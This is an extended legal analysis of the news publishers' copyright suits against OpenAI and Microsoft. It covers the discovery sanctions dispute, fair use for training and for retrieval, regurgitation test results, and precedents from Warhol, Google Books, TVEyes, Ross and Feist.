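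OpenAI answered the sanctions motion in mid-August, accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that OpenAI described its conduct as routine for a heavily litigated case.

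The court has supported some of the publishers' complaints. OpenAI first delivered the 20 million conversations with 19 billion redactions. Wang said these made the data "unusable", and OpenAI had to produce the conversations again with fewer. She also ordered a second deposition of Monaco after finding him poorly prepared for the first. But a judge can criticize a company's conduct in discovery without concluding that it concealed proof of infringement.

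The publishers want the court to:

- bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million sample for any purpose
- find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" grounding on and regurgitation of their articles
- forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and tell the jury that the finding is binding
- make OpenAI pay their legal and expert costs.

The penalties the court can impose depend partly on why the evidence is missing. Under the federal rules, the harshest penalties for losing electronic records require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A court can also treat facts as established when a party disobeys a discovery order, and the publishers cite decisions that allow this for negligence alone. The publishers rely on both grounds, so they could get at least some of what they want without proving that OpenAI acted deliberately.

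Barring OpenAI from using the sample would already hurt its defence. OpenAI's expert searched the sample's 20 million conversations and found only 24 word-for-word passages from the plaintiffs' articles, a number the company relies on heavily. OpenAI would probably lose the 96 percent figure too, if it comes from the same conversations. The publishers could still use the sample.

A finding of systematic grounding would help the publishers more, because they could return to Stein for summary judgment on ChatGPT's retrieval without having to prove from incomplete logs that it was widespread. OpenAI could still argue that the copying was fair or that it had an implied licence. The publishers might still have to show which articles ChatGPT copied, because a general finding wouldn't identify the works on which they could claim damages. If the court denies the motion, they will have to prove their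 case from a sample they consider skewed.

Stein can still rule now on OpenAI's request for judgment on Browse, but the federal rules let a judge postpone or deny such a request when the other side shows that it can't yet obtain essential facts. He could therefore decide the claims about Copilot first and leave Browse for later. The Copilot ruling would not necessarily settle the claims about ChatGPT. If Stein held that Microsoft may reuse text it had lawfully indexed for search, for instance, OpenAI would still have to defend copying the pages that ChatGPT fetched only to write an answer.

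## Whether training on news articles is fair use

The missing ChatGPT logs matter much less to the dispute over training than to the one over retrieval, because OpenAI acknowledges that it trained on news articles. The parties mostly disagree about the purpose of the copying and about how much it matters that the finished models seldom repeat the articles.

### What OpenAI copied the articles for

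OpenAI says it copied text to "distill broad patterns of human language and facts about the world". Reporters write for human readers, but only software processed these copies. OpenAI adds that it wanted "generalist" models that could switch between many tasks, so it collected text of every kind and did not single out news. It concedes that it may have copied entire articles, but argues that the amount was reasonable because it designed the models not to display protected text.

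OpenAI also argues that news has little expression to protect. Its examples are sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. These are easy cases for that argument, because a long investigative feature has far more protected expression. The publishers' claims cover both kinds of article.

One difficulty with OpenAI's account is that a model learns by predicting a reporter's next word, so the company needed the expression as well as the facts. OpenAI answers that nobody owns language, grammar or style. Sag calls this sort of copying "non-expressive use", in which a developer has to copy expression as an intermediate step but does not ordinarily pass it on to the public. He notes that courts accepted the same reasoning for search engines, plagiarism detectors and reverse engineering.

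According to PayAuthors' summary of their October opposition, the publishers object that the companies copied whole articles for the same purpose the articles serve, which is to deliver news. Citing *Warhol*, the publishers also argue that the companies needed a justification for the copying and had none, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalise (to handle tasks beyond the examples they learned from).

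That admission helps the publishers on justification but weakens their argument about the value of their work. The plaintiffs told Stein at the June 2025 tutorial that the models depend on the publishers' high-quality work, which is harder to argue if the models would have generalised just as well without news. OpenAI has a similar problem, because it says it wanted the models to learn facts about the world as well as language, and many of those facts first appeared in newspapers. A model trained without news might write well but learn much less about the 1951 pennant race. As PayAuthors describes it, the experts' admission concerns generalising and leaves open whether OpenAI needed news for the facts.

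### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

OpenAI took much of its language from the two California rulings of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called training on books "transformative—spectacularly so". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria saw "no serious question" that the first fair use factor favoured Meta. Both judges accepted that copying entire books was reasonable for training.

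The plaintiffs in *Bartz* challenged only what Anthropic put into its models, not the text its chatbot, Claude, gave users, so Alsup could consider training by itself. The news plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT and Copilot give users infringing text, so Stein faces a question that Alsup did not.

*Kadrey* is a riskier precedent for OpenAI. Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" for training material. He was worried about market dilution, in which large amounts of machine-written work reduce demand for human work without copying it. Meta won largely because the plaintiffs had barely raised the point and had little evidence for it. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the news publishers devote a section of their motion to market dilution and quote Chhabria's view that news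 markets may be especially vulnerable to it. Both sides now cite *Kadrey*, OpenAI on the purpose of training and the publishers on market harm.

Neither ruling binds Stein, because a trial judge's decision is not a precedent that other judges must follow. Even if the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had upheld both rulings, its decisions would not bind a court in New York. The Ninth Circuit will not review *Bartz*, because Anthropic settled the case.

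### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* on appeal

A more recent decision, from an appeals court, favors the publishers. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross Intelligence, which Thomson Reuters had sued in Delaware, part of that circuit. The News/Media Alliance had filed its brief on retrieval in that appeal ten months earlier.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross trained its tool on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions that might answer it. The contractor's writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and they labelled each passage "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The passage labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The software learned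 from these examples which passages answer which questions.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although Ross had told the court that it was about the future of legal AI. She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a "highly similar purpose" in the hope of competing directly with Westlaw. This was easy to show because Ross had run advertisements comparing the two products and some law firms had switched.

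The decision does not bind Stein either. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately. The trial judge had made the same distinction in 2025. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, complained that the judge never explained why the distinction mattered, or how Ross's copying differed from other computational uses that courts had approved.

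Lawyers on the two sides of the wider AI dispute disagree sharply about the appeal. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the Copyright Alliance's view. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance calls the decision a "disservice to fair use" and says the court got merger wrong. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to state an idea. It could also matter for news, since there are few ways to report a final score.

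*Ross* helps the publishers more if Stein describes the purpose of training narrowly. Ross copied legal research material to build a legal research tool, so the purposes looked alike on almost any description. OpenAI says it copied news, along with everything else, to build a model that can also write computer code and explain science. The publishers say it copied news to build something that answers questions about the news. Both descriptions are true. I expect the broad one to fit pretraining better, because OpenAI trains a model once for all its uses, but the Times tries to make the narrow one fit by alleging that the companies gave its articles "particular emphasis."

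### The Justice Department's statement

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) is the strongest outside support for OpenAI on training. Courts judge fair use one use at a time, so the department considers training separately from a model's outputs. In training, a developer copies text so that a model can learn statistical patterns. The department argues that this process cannot replace the original articles because it shows the public nothing. In its view, later outputs might infringe, but they should not bear on the "transformative nature (or any other aspect)" of training.

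The department also rejects Chhabria's dilution theory. It gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. On Chhabria's logic, the department says, she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that learning from a text is itself a wrong. But because one novelist cannot flood a market, it doesn't address scale, which was Chhabria's concern.

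Much of the statement is about policy. The department warns that compulsory licensing would slow American AI companies, help foreign competitors and limit the market to the few firms that could afford the fees. The department takes no position on whether a licensing system would work.

The department's statement says it focuses on training, and it never mentions retrieval, whether as web search, grounding or RAG. It describes how language models work in three stages: collecting data, training, and producing outputs from what the model learned. It doesn't defend data collection either, which the department also calls "pre-training". OpenAI uses that word for the learning itself.

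One footnote even helps the publishers a little on retrieval. The department observes that publishers can sell AI developers access to "real-time, pay-walled, proprietary, and other content" whether or not training is fair use, and that some have done so. Much like the News/Media Alliance, the department treats current reporting as having a market separate from training, but it does not say that developers must pay for such access.

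Ross also tried to use the statement by drawing the Third Circuit's attention to it, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost a few weeks later, but the loss is weak evidence about the department's argument, because that argument concerned large language models, which Ross's product did not use.

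The news plaintiffs answered the department on September 28 in a 21-page filing, which PayAuthors summarises. Their complaint about timing is fair, because the department filed three days before the summary judgment motions and so relied on the Times's allegations and OpenAI's description of its safeguards, without the parties' evidence. Most of the department's argument is legal, though, and does not depend on that evidence.

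Two of their other complaints are weaker:

- They say the department did not engage with the Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training. In fact the department attacks the report's support for market dilution as "threadbare". It does pass over the report's view of pirated sources. Lowenstein Sandler explains that the Office thought fair use unlikely when a developer copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing material, especially where licences are reasonably available.
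- They say the department departed from the White House's March 2026 framework, which encourages licensing. But the department quotes that framework for the view that training does not violate copyright law, and says the President wants Congress to leave open when licences are required.

The publishers add that licences already exist and that the fees are small compared with what AI developers spend. This is a better reply to the warning about foreign competition than to the legal argument, because the law may not require a fee even if developers can afford it. Stein does not have to defer to the department or the Copyright Office.

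### How often the models repeat articles

The department assumed that models rarely reproduce their training data. The parties have since filed evidence on the point. OpenAI describes four kinds of test, including the publishers' own:

| Test | Who ran it | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of real conversations | OpenAI's expert | 20 million ChatGPT logs | 24 word-for-word passages |
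| Prompts about articles | OpenAI's expert | 710 random works, over 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
| Adversarial prompts, designed to force copying | OpenAI's expert | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3 percent of the works' content on average |
| Large-scale extraction | Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Partial copying of under 2.6 percent of works, and on average under 4.4 percent of each of those |

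The search of ChatGPT logs is the best evidence of what ordinary users see. It found 24 passages in 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. The expert for the Times and the Daily News group found 1.1 per million, so the two sides nearly agree. The other plaintiffs' experts reported lower rates, down to 0.02 per million for The Intercept, but those rates don't measure the same quantity, because a search for one small outlet's articles will find fewer matches than a search for six million Times articles.

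The passages were short, with the longest at 29 and 43 words. PPC Land also reports that the parties' experts identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations in their opening reports, or about 0.6 per million. OpenAI's expert thought the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them.

A rate per conversation can understate copying among people who ask about news, since the total also includes conversations about things like recipes and homework. If only one conversation in a hundred concerned news, the 24 passages would come to 120 per million news conversations, which is still very few. But even a low rate can produce many copies when there are many users. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, 1.2 per million would mean 1,200 copied passages a week. The search also counted only word-for-word copying, so it missed any close paraphrases. And it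 tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards in place, which include training them to refuse requests for verbatim text, so a low rate may mean that the models retain little of the articles or that the safeguards keep them from reproducing what they retain.

The prompts covered 710 randomly selected works, so the expert can generalise from them to the rest, within limits. When a test finds nothing in 710 independent tries, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 710, or 0.4 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Among 10.8 million works, that is some 45,000 articles that ChatGPT might repeat under the same conditions. The 68,000 outputs do not narrow this much, because they include nearly a hundred for each article. Models also memorise text more readily when it appears many times in the training data, and a random sample from a century of newspapers will mostly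 miss the widely copied pieces.

The expert chose one work at random from each of 19 outlets and used about 500 adversarial prompts on each. This was a serious attempt to extract text, but 19 works are too few to represent millions. The average also doesn't show how much the results varied between works. ChatGPT might have repeated about 2 percent of every work, or 44 percent of one and nothing from the other 18, and the difference would matter a good deal to a copyright owner.

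OpenAI objects that no ordinary user has access to the models and settings the publishers used for their 250 million prompts, or would try so hard. That is a good objection to using the results as a measure of everyday copying. But the publishers can still use them to show that some of their text remains recoverable from the models, which bears on OpenAI's claim that its models do not store data. The percentages are small, but the collection is so large that 2.6 percent of the Times's works alone would be about 157,000 articles. For a 1,000-word article, 4.4 percent is 44 words.

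OpenAI compares that 4.4 percent with the 16 percent of a book that the plaintiffs' experts extracted in *Authors Guild v. Google*, which Google still won. The comparison helps OpenAI on how much text can be extracted, but it helps less on control over the output, because Google decided which snippets its tool would display, while OpenAI has to rely on training and filters to stop passages it never meant to release.

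### Why rare copying does not settle the training question

A passage that ChatGPT repeats years after training may itself infringe copyright, and OpenAI accepts that a claim about a particular output would need its own analysis. But finding 24 such passages, or none, cannot show whether OpenAI copied millions of articles for a proper purpose.

Sag supports the Justice Department on most points but thinks it separates training from outputs too completely. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. He says it would be artificial to ignore those outputs when judging why someone made the training copies. He thinks outputs become strong evidence about training when a model infringes often and in ordinary use. ChatGPT is far from doing so on the parties' own numbers, so the regurgitation evidence, though limited, favours OpenAI.

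But it doesn't answer the publishers' other arguments. They say that training served the same purpose as their articles, that it harms a market for licences, and that machine-written news will compete with theirs even where it copies nothing. All three arguments could apply to a model that never repeated a sentence. The clearest example is *Ross*, where the tool wrote no text and showed users only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. Ross still lost, because it had copied Westlaw's headnotes to build a competing product.

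## Whether retrieving an article to answer a question is fair use

OpenAI defends training partly by pointing out how general it was, but in retrieval, ChatGPT fetches a particular article because of what that article says about the question a user has just asked. The purpose of the copying, which is the first fair use factor, is therefore harder for OpenAI to defend in retrieval than in training. The company's best reply is that it copies the article only to get the facts.

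Fair use matters only if there is a copy in the legal sense, and some computer copies are too brief to count. In *Cartoon Network*, the Second Circuit held that holding each piece of a television programme in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds did not create a copy. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), text that a chatbot fetches from an outside source may be similarly short-lived, but many chat systems keep it so that users can ask follow-up questions. OpenAI instead seeks judgment on Browse on the grounds of fair use and implied licence.

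### What the companies fetch the articles for

The publishers argue in their October filing, which PayAuthors summarises, that grounding is not transformative because an answer about the news serves the same purpose as the article. In the earlier example, a county newspaper spent three months investigating contaminated wells. A resident who wants to know which wells are unsafe could read the article or ask a chatbot that fetches it and lists them. Either way, the resident is using the newspaper's work to learn what the newspaper found.

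OpenAI says that publishers' purpose is to report the news and try to engage readers, while Browse is "an interactive research tool" that analyses public web pages, extracts facts and writes an original response with citations. It gives the example of a user who has ChatGPT read fifty sources on hurricanes, headphones or House hearings and gets a synthesis of the key facts.

That description fits the headphones much better than the wells. None of the reviewers published the comparison that an answer can draw from fifty reviews. But if only one newspaper has tested the wells, there are no other sources to combine, and the answer can be little more than a shorter version of its article. PPC Land reports that the publishers' brief also lists tools that outside developers built on OpenAI's platform, including "Bypass Paywall", "Remove Paywall" and "Article Reader", which summarises a paywalled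 article when the user supplies its address. OpenAI did not write these tools, and their names don't prove that they worked. But asking for the key points of one named article looks even less like research, because the user is not asking for a survey of public sources.

OpenAI's other argument on purpose is that users never see the fetched page. It says courts have favoured this kind of internal copying, in which someone copies a protected work to get at the unprotected material in it. Two of its precedents show how the argument works:

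- In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), a company wanted property data that Wisconsin towns kept in a copyrighted database program. The Seventh Circuit said that copying the program would be fair use if there were no other way to get the data out.
- In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a maker of video games copied Sega's games to find out how to make its own run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair, because Accolade needed it to reach the functional parts of the code.

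Neither case involved news. The owner of the database program had not collected the property data, so it was using its copyright to control information that other people had gathered. The county newspaper gathered its own facts. The Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about telephone directories, that copyright does not reward that effort, so the newspaper doesn't own the list of wells. But a court may be less willing to excuse copying that lets a rival deliver the same information to the same readers. Accolade's games, by contrast, were new and did not give players the content of Sega's.

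OpenAI's argument also depends on how much of an article's expression reaches the user. If ChatGPT fetches an article and returns one date from it, the company has a good claim that it copied the text only to get a fact. That claim is much weaker if the answer follows the article's structure and repeats its best phrases.

### *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*

The publishers rely on *Warhol* to argue that putting an article into new words is not enough to make the use fair. In 1981 Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince. Three years later Vanity Fair paid her $400 for a licence to use the photograph once, as Andy Warhol's reference for an illustration. Warhol made a series of pictures from it. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put another picture from the series on a commemorative cover, and Goldsmith received nothing.

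The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith. Magazines had used both her photograph and Warhol's picture, each a portrait of Prince, to illustrate stories about him, and the foundation had licensed Warhol's picture commercially. Warhol's style gave the picture a new look and perhaps a new meaning, but the Court said that this was not enough to decide the first factor. Someone who copies a work commercially and for much the same purpose needs some further justification.

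Much of that reasoning applies to a chatbot. ChatGPT's answer can serve the same purpose as the article it draws on, and OpenAI runs a commercial service. Rewriting the article in a different style would not be a sufficient defence under *Warhol*. Goldsmith also sold licences to magazines, which were the foundation's customers too, much as publishers now sell AI companies access to current articles.

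The main difference is what the public received. The magazine cover showed an image based on Goldsmith's, and the foundation no longer disputed that the two were substantially similar. ChatGPT's users normally receive text whose similarity to the article is in dispute. *Warhol* doesn't explain how to treat a copy that nobody sees and that a company makes only to extract facts. OpenAI cites a later Second Circuit decision, *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), for the view that a copier may be justified when it provides a valuable service without giving the public access to the copy. But the website in that case had simply republished a photograph, and the Second Circuit reversed a trial judge's finding of fair use.

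The publishers argue that copying news for training was not justified because the models did not need it to generalise, but this hardly helps them on retrieval. Even a chatbot that learned English without newspapers can't report last night's school board vote unless someone who was there has written about it. But OpenAI needs the information, not the reporter's wording, so its justification depends on the claim that it copies the wording only to get the facts.

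A court's answer under *Warhol* can also depend on how broadly it describes the purpose. A chatbot shares a newspaper's purpose if the court describes it as "telling people about current events", but not if the court describes the chatbot's purpose as "searching many sources and combining what they say". The trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* chose a narrow, commercial description. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* recounts that he found no further purpose because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. If Stein described retrieval in the same way, the publishers would probably win the first factor whenever an answer competed directly with an article.

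### *Authors Guild v. Google*

OpenAI's most useful precedent is the Google Books decision, which also binds Judge Stein. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books without asking their authors, so that anyone could search for a word and find the books that contained it. Users could also see "snippets", short passages around the search term. In 2015 the Second Circuit ruled that the project was fair use, though it said the project tested the boundaries of the doctrine.

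Google's limits on snippets, which the U.S. Copyright Office lists, mattered a great deal to that result. A search displayed at most three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page long, and repeating the search brought up the same three. Google permanently blocked part of every page and the whole of one page in ten. It turned snippets off for dictionaries and cookbooks, where a few lines might be all the searcher needed, and for any book whose copyright owner asked.

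The court also considered readers who find what they need in a snippet and never buy the book. Its example was a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography gives the year, 1921, and the student has no further use for the book. The court accepted that the author might lose a sale this way but held that the loss did not count, because copyright does not protect the date. It said Google could even have answered the student's question itself, using information from the biography, without infringing the copyright.

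That passage, written seven years before ChatGPT appeared, describes something very like a chatbot. OpenAI relies on it to argue that the publishers have suffered no harm that copyright recognises, even if Browse paraphrases or summarises the facts in their articles. The publishers seem unlikely to win a claim about the landfall time of Hurricane Helene while that passage remains good law.

But the passage is a limited defence of retrieval, because it concerns what Google could tell the student. The court had already approved Google's reason for scanning the biography, which was to make books searchable. OpenAI fetches an article only to answer the question. Stein could accept that ChatGPT may state the year without deciding that OpenAI may copy a biography solely to find that year. Microsoft's position is closer to Google's, because it copied the page for Bing's search index.

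Like Google Books, ChatGPT names its sources and links to them, and OpenAI says that it limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. But Google's tool gave people information about books, such as whether a given book mentioned polio, while ChatGPT gives them information about the world, as a newspaper does. Google's fixed snippets were also awkward to read and incomplete, so interested readers went to the book. A chatbot's developers want its answers to be complete enough that users don't need to look elsewhere.

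Google also displayed the same snippets every time, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer each time and can reproduce far too much of an article. The *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the Daily News group, alleges that on March 22, 2024, Copilot gave a user the entire text of a Chicago Tribune article published the day before, without a prominent link to the newspaper's site. It also alleges that Copilot reproduced nearly all of a New York Daily News story about the Yankees' schedule. An ordinary Bing result would have shown far less. Two examples can't establish how often this happened, but Google's design made such a result impossible.

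The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in its amicus brief that Google Books is distinguishable and that *Warhol* has significantly undermined the older decisions on which OpenAI and Microsoft rely. It makes the same argument about two image search cases, *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), in which the Ninth Circuit let search engines display small copies of photographs because people used them to find pictures rather than to enjoy them. The Alliance told the Copyright Office that the Google Books search tool provided information about the books, while generative AI produces new material that competes with the works it was trained on. It also stressed Google's safeguards.

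The brief describes Google's tool fairly, and the image search cases do favour links over answers, but its claim about *Warhol* goes too far. The Supreme Court cited *Google Books* with approval in *Warhol*, and the Second Circuit had asked in that earlier case whether Google's snippets could replace the books. Judge Stein will most likely treat the two decisions as consistent and ask whether a retrieved answer is more like a snippet or the magazine cover in *Warhol*.

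### *Fox News v. TVEyes* and *Associated Press v. Meltwater*

Three years later, the Second Circuit found a limit to its Google Books reasoning in a case about TVEyes. The service recorded nearly everything on more than 1,400 television and radio channels and used the captions to make the recordings searchable. Its clients, who included journalists, companies and political campaigns, paid about $500 a month. They could search for a name and watch clips in which someone had said it. Each clip could run up to ten minutes, and clients could watch as many as they wanted, download them and send them to other people.

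Fox challenged the clips on appeal but not the search index. The court thought TVEyes had a modestly transformative purpose because it let clients find a few relevant minutes in a vast amount of television. That tipped the first fair use factor slightly in TVEyes's favor. The court still ruled against TVEyes, because its clips could run ten minutes, longer than most news segments, which usually let a client watch everything Fox had broadcast on the topic, and because TVEyes was making money from material it should have licensed.

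The TVEyes decision gives publishers considerable support. TVEyes searched the news on request and delivered the relevant part, as Browse does, and it lost even though its efficiency was a real benefit. The decision also suggests that OpenAI should not rely too heavily on winning the first factor, because Stein could agree that Browse is partly a research tool and still find that it gives users too much.

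OpenAI responds that TVEyes gave its clients Fox's broadcasts unchanged, while ChatGPT writes something new. That is a large difference for a typical answer. It doesn't apply to the Chicago Tribune example if the allegation is correct, because Copilot would then have given users the article's text unchanged. Detailed summaries fall between these cases, and TVEyes offered nothing comparable.

*Meltwater* is closer to Browse in its technology but has less authority, because a trial judge on Stein's own court decided it, so her ruling does not bind him. Meltwater's software crawled news websites and sent corporate clients reports on the articles that matched their search terms. For each article, the report gave the headline, a link, the opening lines and a sentence around the matching word. The Associated Press sued over 33 articles, and the excerpts contained between 4.5 and 61 percent of each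 article.

In 2013, Judge Denise Cote rejected Meltwater's claim that it was a search engine, finding that it sold a clipping service to clients who wanted the excerpts themselves. Those clients followed the links less than once in a thousand times. It also mattered to her that Meltwater's software republished parts of articles automatically, without adding commentary or insight.

The publishers could use *Meltwater* against a chatbot that provides links, because a link doesn't turn an answer into a search result if almost nobody clicks it. Judge Cote treated the lack of clicks as evidence of Meltwater's purpose as well as of the harm to the Associated Press. It also mattered that Meltwater copied the articles' opening lines, where reporters put the most important facts. A chatbot asked for the news will often look for the same facts.

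Meltwater's clients received the reporters' actual sentences, which again weakens the comparison. The snippets that Bing sends to ChatGPT resemble Meltwater's excerpts, but only the software receives them. Judge Cote's objection that Meltwater added nothing also doesn't apply well to an answer that compares several reports. Her decision came two years before Google Books, so she couldn't consider what the Second Circuit said there about snippets and facts.

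### The Copyright Office on retrieval

In its May 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office was more doubtful about retrieval than about training. It thought that training a general model on a large and diverse collection would often be transformative. Retrieval "requires separate consideration", it wrote, because a system fetches individual works relevant to a user's prompt to improve the response. The Office said that retrieval was less likely to be transformative when the aim was to summarise or abridge the retrieved works, "such as news articles, as opposed to hyperlinks".

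The Copyright Office also thought that retrieval could replace the original in the market. It reasoned that answers that draw on retrieved text may be more likely to contain protected expression, and that users who get what they need from the answer will not pay for the article.

The News/Media Alliance had asked for much of this when it met the Office in April 2024. The report cites the Alliance's letter about that meeting as evidence that retrieval particularly concerns news organisations. The Alliance strongly supported the report when it appeared, according to MediaPost's *News Media Alliance Applauds U.S. Copyright Office's Report On Gen AI Training*.

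The passage gives the publishers only limited support. It is one paragraph in a long report about training, and it contrasts summaries with hyperlinks, although ChatGPT usually provides both. It doesn't discuss answers that take one fact from each of several articles. The Office introduces its precedents with "cf.", which signals support by analogy, and many of them involve much closer copying. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), for instance, the Second Circuit found nothing transformative in English "abstracts" of Japanese business news, because they were mostly direct translations. OpenAI cites the same decision for the court's statement that facts are free to use. Both uses of the case are correct, since the court protected the articles' wording and structure but not their facts.

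The U.S. Department of Justice says the report deserves no deference, noting that the Register of Copyrights, who issued it, is contesting her removal from office. But the department was attacking the report's support for market dilution and did not criticize the passage on retrieval. It also conceded that an output might not be transformative if the model "reconstructs and disseminates" an original work.

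### Factual works and whole articles

The second factor slightly favours OpenAI but is unlikely to decide the case. News is factual and the articles are published, and OpenAI argues that both points favour fair use for Browse as well as for training. The Supreme Court has said that copying a news broadcast may have a better claim to fair use than copying a film. But the Second Circuit wrote in Google Books that nobody could seriously argue that others may freely copy and redistribute news reports just because the reports are factual, and it repeated this when it ruled against TVEyes.

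The third factor, the amount taken, depends on which copy the court examines. The publishers say the companies copied articles whole. OpenAI replies that Browse passes only a limited excerpt of each page to the model and shows users none of it. It relies on the principle from Google Books that what matters is how much the public can see, not how much the company copied along the way. Fetching the whole page also has a practical purpose, because software must read an article to find the relevant paragraph.

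The U.S. Copyright Office accepts the principle about what the public can see, provided that the safeguards work, but it found copying entire works for AI training harder to justify than Google's scanning. A search tool needs the full text of a book to report whether a word appears in it, but generative AI does more than provide information about the works it copied. Retrieval is somewhere between the two. Browse needs the page to find the passage, just as Google needed the full book, but it then uses the passage to answer the user's question.

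Articles are also much shorter than books, so a limit that protects an author may not protect a newspaper. A Google snippet was an eighth of a printed page, or perhaps 40 words, so three would come to 120 words. That is about a tenth of one percent of a 100,000-word biography but 20 percent of a 600-word news story. Google turned snippets off for dictionaries because a few lines could give readers everything they needed, and the same is true of many news stories. The plaintiffs' experts in the Google case extracted 16 percent of a book, but only in scattered fragments. The court warned that a continuous passage of that size would "raise a very different question".

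### How the two rulings could diverge

Stein could find that training is fair use and retrieval is not by focusing on how much a particular article contributes. One article among billions of pages has almost no influence on how a trained model writes, but a fetched article may supply nearly everything in the answer. The articles' age also matters. OpenAI calls the works it allegedly trained on "literally, old news" and says that two-thirds of the Times articles in the case appeared before 1981, but it can't say that about a report ChatGPT fetched an hour after publication. The Times also argues that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are different because the plaintiffs there did not show that AI outputs competed with their work, Axios reports. That competition is easiest to see when a chatbot uses today's newspaper to answer a question about today's news.

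The opposite result, in which training is unfair but retrieval is fair, is less likely but quite possible. The U.S. Copyright Office regards the way writers select and arrange words as the essence of expression, and because models learn from that arrangement, it rejects the argument that training is inherently "non-expressive". A judge who agreed, and who shared Chhabria's concern about market dilution, could find training unfair but still approve of Browse. Browse takes a few passages for their facts, names the source and links to it, and does what the Second Circuit said Google could do for the student with the question about Roosevelt. Stein has already shown some sympathy for this view. Hussain and Gordils (2025) explain in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* that he found the summaries then at issue in the news cases differed from the articles in style, tone and length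 and took only unprotected elements. He has not said whether any outputs are fair use.

Stein could also rule separately on different parts of retrieval. As the U.S. Department of Justice points out, the Second Circuit separately considered Google's search function, its snippets and the digital copies it gave to libraries, even though it approved all three. In *TVEyes*, it rejected fair use for the clips but left the search index in place. Stein might similarly allow OpenAI to receive snippets, choose pages, and answer with a fact and a link, but not to produce a substitute for an article.

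That division makes sense for answers but is hard to apply to the fetched copy. ChatGPT makes the same copy of the article about the wells whether it then gives the user the name of one well or a five-paragraph summary of the investigation, and when it makes the copy, it may not be clear which the user will get. Stein would have to judge the copy by what Browse usually does with it. The best evidence of that is in the ChatGPT conversation logs, so he may have to resolve the sanctions dispute before deciding whether fetching the articles was fair use.

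## When an answer takes facts and when it takes expression

Fetching an article and answering from it are separate acts. To prove that the answer infringes, the publisher must show that it owns a valid copyright, that the defendant actually copied the article, and that the answer is "substantially similar" to the parts that copyright protects. When a chatbot has fetched an article and links to it, actual copying is easy to prove, so the argument is mostly about similarity. If the answer isn't similar enough, it doesn't infringe, and the court doesn't need to decide whether the answer was fair use.

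Judges in New York usually ask whether an ordinary reader would overlook the differences between two texts and conclude that one came from the other. This test would be unfair to a defendant when both texts report the same event, because they are bound to look alike. For works that mix protected and unprotected material, courts therefore apply a stricter "more discerning observer" test (explained in Willett, *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*). The judge sets aside the unprotected material, such as the facts in a news article, and compares only what is left.

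### Why nobody owns the news

The modern rule comes from *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Rural, a Kansas telephone company, refused to license its white pages to Feist, which published directories for wider areas. Feist copied the listings it needed anyway. Two lower courts found infringement, and the Supreme Court reversed them. Rural had gathered the names and numbers but had not created them, and putting them in alphabetical order took no originality. The Court added that a writer who presents facts in original words can own those words, so others may copy the facts but not the precise wording.

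OpenAI cites *Feist* on the first page of its argument and says the news plaintiffs cannot stop it from telling users that Gustavo Dudamel is the New York Philharmonic's new music director, or that the new iPhone's battery lasts 24 hours and 31 minutes. Somebody had to run a phone down to get the battery figure, and Ziff Davis, one of the plaintiffs, earns part of its revenue from product tests. Under *Feist*, anyone who reads the review may still repeat the number.

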